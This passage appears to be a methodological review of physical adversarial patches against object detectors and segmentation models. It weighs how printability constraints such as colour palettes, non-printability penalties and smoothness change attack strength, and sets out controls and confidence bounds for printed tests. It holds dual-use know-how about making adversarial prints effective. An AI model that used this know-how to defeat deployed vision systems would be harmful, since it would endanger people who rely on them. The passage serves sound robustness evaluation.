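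With all four constraints, the success rate of a 1.2-metre decal on SegFormer-B0 fell from 0.042 to 0.001, using the same decal size, number of steps and training images. The constraints removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but the absolute drop was only 0.041 because the unconstrained decal was already weak.

None of this loss can be attributed to colour alone, because the comparison adds the palette together with three other constraints. The reference design also divides the decal into regions, which reduces the number of adjustable values from 196,608 to 378. Isolating the palette's effect would require comparing decals made under the first two constraints with decals made under the first three, both fully optimised. Shrestha and colleagues tested all five levels of constraint with 400 optimisation steps each. Attack success peaked with the band limit and smoothness penalty, but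 they discount this result because 400 steps were too few to optimise the less constrained decals.

Other results from the study also suggest that short optimisations understate how much the constraint weakens the attack. After 1,000 steps, the success rate was 0.171 for a decal with free pixels and 0.147 for a constrained one. After 3,000 steps, the rates were 0.265 and 0.127. The two comparisons used different sets of test images, and the free-pixel decals were optimised without simulated printing changes, so these figures don't measure the loss exactly. They are consistent with the idea that a decal with many adjustable values needs longer to reach its full strength.

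In a comparison of 2-metre decals seen from almost directly above, success fell from 0.555 without constraints to 0.223 with them. The constrained decal had 6,000 optimisation steps and the unconstrained one had 3,000, and the two runs also used different settings for dividing the decal into regions. Since the constrained decal did much worse despite the extra steps, the constraints probably weaken the attack substantially. The size of the effect is unknown, because the extra steps may have reduced the gap and the different region settings may have widened or narrowed it.

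The estimated loss of attack strength also depends on the baseline a tester subtracts to account for the effect of an ordinary object. In the 3,000-step comparison, subtracting the near-zero success of the unoptimised reference design leaves about 0.264 for free pixels and 0.126 for the constrained decal, a loss of roughly half. But a plain grey square of the same size scored 0.082, and subtracting that instead leaves 0.183 and 0.045, a loss of three-quarters.

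Constraints can also weaken an attack without changing its success rate. For each of 24 images taken from directly above, Shrestha and colleagues optimised one decal with free pixels and another with all four constraints. Every decal succeeded, but the free-pixel decals removed 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal from the model's prediction, while the constrained ones removed 26.2%. When almost all attacks succeed or almost all fail, testers need a graded measure like this to see how much a constraint weakens the attack.

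### Removing the non-printability score

The non-printability score (NPS) is a penalty rather than a strict limit, so how much it weakens an attack should depend on its weight. Ablations, which remove one component and repeat the test, rarely cover the NPS. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) report numbers from one that does in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. They tested patches digitally against the person detector YOLOv2 and measured its average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so a lower value means a stronger patch.

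| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch, with NPS | 24.97 |
| Same approach, without NPS | 44.60 |

The patch without the NPS was about 20 points weaker, whereas it should have been stronger if the penalty reduced attack strength. Bagley and colleagues reasonably conclude only that leaving out the penalty did not help. They describe one patch as Thys and colleagues' and say they generated the other themselves, so the two may also differ in training details and random starting values. With only one patch of each kind, the comparison cannot show whether the penalty helped or the weaker patch came from an unlucky optimisation run.

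Their own patches reduced average precision to 22.23 and 16.28 without NPS, which also makes it doubtful that a strong patch needs the penalty. The patches consist of superpixels, connected regions of a single colour, whose boundaries and colours change during the optimisation. Grouping pixels only after the optimisation gave a weaker attack, with an average precision of 30.64, which also suggests that constraints should be applied during the optimisation.

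Bagley and colleagues also varied the level of detail, from 500 to 4,000 superpixels per patch. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 were ineffective, and using more than that brought no improvement. Removing the smoothness penalty made a negligible difference on average, but superpixels already provide flat areas, so the penalty may matter more in an ordinary patch.

For the physical test, they placed life-sized cardboard figures behind a screen that displayed the patches. They left out the NPS because a screen reproduces colours differently from a printer. At most distances from 2 to 9 metres, the superpixel patches lowered the detector's confidence more than Thys and colleagues' patch did. This suggests that coarse regions help in front of a real camera, but the test used no ink or paper.

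Papers that print their patches tend not to establish how much each fabrication constraint weakens the attack. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes both an NPS and a smoothness penalty, but its ablations cover the simulated changes in view, colour and weather. Woo and Lee vary the smoothness weight but keep the NPS weight at 0.01, and leave a joint test of the two to future work. Tan and colleagues' ablation covers how they combine several detectors.

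*DAP* (2023) makes patches resemble ordinary images. Removing its penalty on the patch's appearance made the patch stronger, reducing the mean average precision of YOLOv3-tiny to 2.54%. For the smoothness penalty, the ablation reports only a visible change, sharper transitions between colours. A limit on appearance can force a pattern away from its strongest colours even if all of them are printable, so the attack strength lost to it doesn't show how much a printability constraint would remove.

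### Did the printability penalty ruin the printed patches?

*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* attributes the failure of its printed patches to the non-printability score (NPS). In the experiments, one small robot car carries a patch meant to make another car's detector mistake a nearby traffic sign for a stop sign. For each sign, the table gives the share of about 1,000 video frames in which the detector reported a stop sign with confidence above 0.5.

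| Real sign | Single patch on a screen | Printed patch with NPS | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Turn | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

(The paper's appendix puts the printed patches' confidence consistently below 0.5. That can't be quite right, since these success rates count only frames above 0.5.)

The printed patches clearly did much worse, but they differed from the screen patches in both loss and medium. The paper doesn't report results for a printed patch optimised without the penalty or a screen patch optimised with it, so no matched comparison supports its explanation.

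The paper's own ablation suggests another explanation. The screen patches were optimised with a small network that predicts how the camera records colours shown on the screen. Without it, the patches still worked in simulation, but their success rate on the real screen fell to zero. The paper describes no such network for printed patches. If they were optimised without a colour model, the ablation gives good reason to expect them to fail. If they were optimised with the screen's model, it would have predicted the wrong colours for paper. Either problem could have made the printed patches fail, even if the NPS had no effect.

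Simulation could have tested the claim before anyone printed a patch, because a penalty that removes the colours the attack needs should weaken the patch there too.

In aerial tests, too, printed patches have failed without the penalty and worked with it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack without any printability penalty and reports that its printed patches were entirely ineffective in drone footage of a Jeep in the desert. Du and colleagues used the NPS penalty, and their printed roof patches reduced a detector's scores for two parked cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. The models and scenes differ too much for these studies to reveal the penalty's effect, but a failed print is not evidence against the penalty.

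### Simulated costs and printed gains

Losses and gains in the table are changes in attack success rate unless the entry names another measure. The colour-map entry comes from PadvFace's test with three people.

| Constraint | Simulated cost | Printed gain | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight measured colours instead of evenly spaced ones | Between −0.120 (a gain, on DeepLabv3) and 0.122 (on CLIPSeg) | Not measured | Good for these decals: Shrestha and colleagues matched the settings and used three seeds, but tested one choice of eight colours on three vehicles |
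| Band limit, smoothness, palette and reference design together | 0.041 on SegFormer-B0 | Not measured | Fair: one run each, with no separate figure for colour |
| Non-printability score | None found; average precision was 24.97 with it and 44.60 without | Not measured | Weak: Bagley and colleagues compared one patch of each kind, perhaps with different training |
| More weight on smoothness | 8 percentage points | 6 percentage points | Fair: *Adversarial T-shirt!* measured both, on one older detector |
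| Superpixels | None found with 1,000 or more; strong loss with fewer | Not measured in print; usually stronger on a screen | Fair for the digital result: Bagley and colleagues tested many patches |
| Penalty on unusual appearance | Present; removing it strengthened the patch | Not measured | Limited: *DAP* reports the ablation for a digital test |
| Colour map during optimisation | Not measured | Similarity to the wearer's reference photograph lower by a further 0.05 | Weak: three people and no repeated optimisations |

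## Judging a result obtained with a printed pattern

Few studies print two patterns that differ in only one constraint, so readers usually have to judge a single printed result. The model may have made errors because of the scene, chance or the presence of an object, whatever its pattern. If it made no errors, the print may have been poor or the tester may have taken too few photographs.

### Photographs with and without the print

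The first safeguard is to photograph the scene twice from the same position, once with the print and once without. If the model misses a vehicle in the clean photograph, missing it again with the print present is not evidence that the print worked. Shrestha and colleagues therefore count a pair of photographs only if the model locates the vehicle in the clean one.

If an attack is scored only on photographs that the model handles correctly without the pattern, too few may remain to calculate a success rate. In one paper's printed test, the detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in 23 of 24 clean photographs, but a segmentation model outlined it well enough in only 5. The paper rightly treats the segmentation success rate as undefined, because reporting zero would have made the model look robust. A tester can check for this problem before printing anything by running the model on photographs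 of the scene without the pattern.

Outdoors, it is hard to obtain exactly matched images with and without the print because cars, clouds and drones move. Du and colleagues compared a detector's average score in videos with the print and in separate videos without it. For one street, they had 4,699 frames with a print and 526 without. If the light was better during those 526 frames, some of the difference in score was due to the weather, not the print. Filming short sequences without the print before and after each printed one would show how much the score varies for other reasons.

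### What any object would have done

A pair still doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the object that carries it. That requires a control with an unoptimised print of the same size in the same place. Shrestha and colleagues used their unoptimised reference design as the control in simulation. The table gives the results of one optimisation run per palette for their four detectors.

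| Detector | Control | Measured palette | Control's share | Evenly spaced palette | Control's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.051 | 67% | 0.053 | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.029 | 38% | 0.032 | 34% |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.053 | 92% | 0.068 | 72% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.041 | 90% | 0.063 | 59% |

Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine tenths of the detectors' raw success rates to the presence of an object. Their figures support this for three detectors, but the share for Faster R-CNN is closer to a third. A plain grey square and a reference design can give different baselines, as they did on SegFormer-B0, so both are worth testing.

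Subtracting the control's success rate is the usual correction, but it can understate a pattern's effect. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, propose counting only the images in which the model still locates the person behind a grey square:

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

Here $G$ is the set of those images, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on image $i$ with the adversarial patch and 0 otherwise.

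Suppose the grey square defeats the model in 40 of 100 images, and the adversarial patch defeats it in the same 40 and in 30 others. The patch's raw success rate is 70%, and subtracting the grey square's 40% leaves 30%. But only the other 60 images can show an effect beyond the grey square's, and the patch defeats the model in 30 of them, so the conditional rate is 50%. When the control success rates are as low as those in the table above, the two corrections give nearly the same result.

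Liang and colleagues worked with digital images, where the same input always gives the same output, but repeated photographs of the same scene vary. If a detector misses a person behind a grey print in a random fifth of photographs, it will also miss the person in a fifth of the second photographs taken after it found them in the first. A useless pattern would then have a conditional rate of 20%. The tester can correct for this by photographing the grey print twice, using the first photograph to select cases and the second to measure the baseline.

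### Twenty-one pairs without a success

For their printed test, Shrestha and colleagues put decals made with the measured palette on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from nearly overhead under three kinds of lighting. Small models can stand in for real vehicles because a vehicle of length $L$ at distance $d$ spans $fL/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Shrinking the vehicle and the distance by the same factor does not change the number of pixels.

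Of the 24 pairs, 21 corresponded to altitudes within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 clean photographs and in all 21 with the decal, so the attack never succeeded.

An observed rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

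$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 21 trials without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.133. The simulation predicted a rate of 0.121, which is below the bound, so the test does not rule it out. At that rate, all 21 trials would fail about one time in fifteen.

| Independent trials, none successful | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.348 |
| 21 | 0.133 |
| 24 | 0.117 |
| 59 | 0.0495 |
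| 299 | 0.010 |

Three more unsuccessful trials, for a total of 24, would have excluded the simulated rate of 0.121, and 59 unsuccessful trials would have excluded a rate of 5%. But planning for exactly 24 would be a mistake, because a single success among them would raise the upper bound to 0.183, and excluding 0.121 would then take 38 trials. Shrestha and colleagues suggest on the order of 100 pairs for a future test, which is a more sensible target.

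All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, but the 21 pairs came from seven camera poses. Pairs from one pose share the vehicle, the viewing angle and how the decal lay, so if the attack fails in one of them it will probably fail in the others. If the pairs from each pose always agreed, there would be only seven independent trials, and the bound would be 0.348.

The truth is probably somewhere between. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

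$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of photographs per pose and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With three photographs per pose and a correlation of 0.5, the 21 pairs are worth about 10.5 independent trials, and the bound is about 0.25. Even this may be generous, since all the poses shared two vehicles and one decal design. To learn how much results vary between prints, a tester has to print the pattern again and mount it again.

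A single pose can account for most of an average effect. With the decal, the detector's confidence fell by 0.024 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. But the average fall in one pose was 0.150, and without that pose the overall average was 0.003. Shrestha and colleagues reasonably treat the fall as an anomaly of that pose.

The paper also reports three excluded pairs of photographs, all taken from too close. The detector found the vehicle in the clean photograph in two of these pairs, and the attack succeeded in one of the two, lowering confidence from 0.570 to 0.356. Including those two pairs would give one success in 23 and an upper bound of 0.19 on the success rate. The exclusion follows from the altitude range, and the simulated attack was also strongest at low altitude, but because the exclusion removes the only success, it shows why such a range should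 be fixed before looking at any results.

The study describes no printed control. An ordinary control wasn't needed, because there were no successes in range to explain, but a positive control, a print that ought to make the detector fail, would have helped. If the detector had still found the vehicle even with a sheet covering most of it, the test would have had little chance of showing a weaker effect.

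### Printed patches seen from the air

Shrestha and colleagues say their result agrees in direction with those of Hartnett and colleagues and of Woo and Lee. The comparison with Hartnett and colleagues is fair, but the one with Woo and Lee isn't, because the printed patches in Woo and Lee's paper worked.

The printed results in Woo and Lee's table also come from an earlier study, by Du and colleagues. The table's caption cites that study, the score ratios match row for row, and the frame totals are the same, so the two papers together provide only one printed test.

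| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Main print | 1.19 × 0.84 m, on the roof | 1.2 m square, on the roof | Scaled decal on a model vehicle |
| Distance | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Footage | 5,783 frames with a print, 1,568 without | 22 videos | 21 pairs in range |
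| Result | Average score multiplied by 0.197 to 0.748 | No frame in which a patch worked | No successes |
| Size-matched printed control | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Du and colleagues' score ratio divides the detector's average score with the print by its average score without it, so it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. If the score without the print is 0.95, a ratio of 0.748 means a score of 0.71 with the print, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car, whereas a ratio of 0.197 means a score of 0.19, and the detector misses it. An average can also hide frames in which the print didn't change the score, so it is useful that Du and colleagues plot detection rates at different thresholds as well.

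The thousands of frames show only three cars, so they provide few independent repeats. In the car park, the ratio was 0.208 for the blue car, 0.509 for the grey one and 0.746 for the white one. The blue car was in shade and the other two in sunlight, so the difference may be due to the car, the light or both.

Without a printed control, we also don't know how much of the fall came from covering part of the roof with paper. Woo and Lee's digital test suggests that it could be a lot. Their detector's mean average precision was 56.22% on clean images, 20.01% with a roof patch of random pixels and 5.98% with an optimised one. Random pixels alone produced 36 of the 50 points lost. For this patch and this measure, that contradicts Woo and Lee's conclusion that the optimised pattern, rather than simple occlusion, caused most of the drop.

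Size is more likely than colour to explain why the printed patches failed in Hartnett and colleagues' test, because the same prints caused many false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone. One patch filled 160 × 160 pixels in satellite images where each pixel covered 30 cm of ground, so the digital patch was equivalent to a sheet 48 metres across. The print was 1.2 metres across. In a digital example, resizing a patch to 89.5% was enough to remove its effect. The team had optimised only one of its eight patches for changes of scale, and that patch did no better in print than the others.

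Their close-up check also had a weak control. The model detected nothing on a white wall, but a wall has none of the detail of a printed patch. A print of random pixels would have shown whether any busy pattern causes false detections.

### Naturalistic patches and a small car's camera

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested printed patches on a stop sign and used printed plain white and black squares as controls. The patches were "naturalistic", meaning that an image generator produced them so that they would look less like noise. The researchers optimised three patches against the detector YOLOv5m, starting from images of a peacock, a dog and a bear. A small research car then ran the lighter detector YOLOv5n on images from its own camera.

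They used three sizes, five distances and three positions on the sign. The table shows some of the changes in the detector's confidence in the stop sign, averaged over the positions.

| Size and distance | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | +0.022 | +0.001 | −0.128 to −0.223 |
| Large, 0.30 m | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.323 to −0.359 |
| Large, 0.60 m | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.041 to −0.106 |
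| Large, 0.90 m | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.004 to −0.013 |

The small patches at 0.30 m are the best evidence that the optimised content mattered, because the plain squares had almost no effect there. The large patches had a bigger effect, but most of it came from covering the sign. The better plain square beat the best optimised patch in seven of the fifteen combinations of size and distance, including all six at 0.60 and 0.90 m.

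A detection threshold could make the result look more decisive than it is. With large patches at 0.30 m, average confidence was 0.51 for the white square and 0.42 for the strongest optimised patch. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to these averages would count the sign as detected with the white square and missed with the optimised patch, although the averages differ by only 0.09.

Each reading is an average over 15 seconds with the car and the sign stationary, which reduces frame-to-frame noise but doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the patch and mounted it again. The clean sign's confidence also went up and down between distances, from 0.71 at 0.38 m to 0.90 at 0.90 m, so I wouldn't interpret changes of one or two hundredths.

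D'Urso and colleagues describe no colour calibration, and their optimisation penalised roughness but not unprintable colours. The patches were weaker at longer distances, which is consistent with their small size in the image. Poor colour reproduction and the switch from one detector to another may also have contributed, and the test can't separate these causes.

### Two conclusions that do not follow

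The first mistake is to call a model robust because a badly calibrated print failed. Suppose a pattern succeeds in 60% of digital images, but in only 5% once the tester replaces its colours with the ones the camera records from the print. If the print then fails in all 40 independent photographs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 7%. That bound applies only to this print, and a pattern optimised with a printer–camera colour map might still succeed against the same model in half of all photographs.

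Hartnett and colleagues come close to this mistake. They acknowledge that other attacks might work, yet conclude that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detection with current models and methods. They tested one kind of attack, mostly optimised it without random transformations, and did not calibrate colour. A printed pattern's failure is better evidence of robustness if the recoloured pattern still works, the four-way comparison of digital and photographed images shows no other fault in the print, and patterns from several optimisation runs also fail.

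If a printed pattern clearly beats its control in independent repeats, it has exposed a weakness in the model, even when its colours printed poorly.

The opposite mistake is to call a model vulnerable to printed patterns because an unprintable digital one succeeded. Liang and colleagues tested eleven object detectors and compact vision-language models and found conditional attack success rates from 9.2% to 78.3%. They conclude that replacing a detector with one of these vision-language models does not make a system less vulnerable to physical attack. However, they applied every patch digitally and acknowledge that they did not measure how well the patches transfer to print.

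Their optimisation included a non-printability score, but it can't have had much influence, because it averages the squared distance to the nearest printable colour and has a weight of 0.01. If channels run from 0 to 1, a patch whose every pixel is 0.3 from the nearest printable colour adds a penalty of only 0.0009, while a detector's confidence can fall by almost 1. The results show that these models are sensitive to patterns in digital images. Recolouring the patches with measurements from a printed chart would be an easy first test of whether the models' ranking holds for printable colours.

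*AdvScene* points out that printability penalties and expectation over transformation improve how testers make a patch, but do not by themselves solve the problem of evaluating it.

### What to state when publishing a printed test

- The printer, ink and material, because together they determine the gamut. D'Urso and colleagues name the car, its camera and its processor, but not the printer or the paper.
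- The print settings, including colour management and rendering intent, because they change the printed colours.
- The chart error, as a median and a 95th percentile, and the largest distance from the pattern's colours to the gamut. Without these, readers can't tell whether a failed print had the intended colours.
- The camera, its exposure and white balance settings, and the number of pixels the pattern fills. The camera affects the recorded colours, and a pattern that fills too few pixels will fail whatever its colours.
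- The light, including its direction and how much it varied, because it determines whether the colour map still applied.
- The results for the clean scene, a plain square and an unoptimised print, each given separately so that readers can choose their own correction.
- The number of separate prints, mountings, camera poses and target objects, with any exclusions, because the number of photographs alone overstates the evidence.
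- The model version, the detection threshold and any text prompt. In Liang and colleagues' test, rewording the prompt raised the same patch's success against MiniCPM-V 4.6 from 9.2% to 42.7%.
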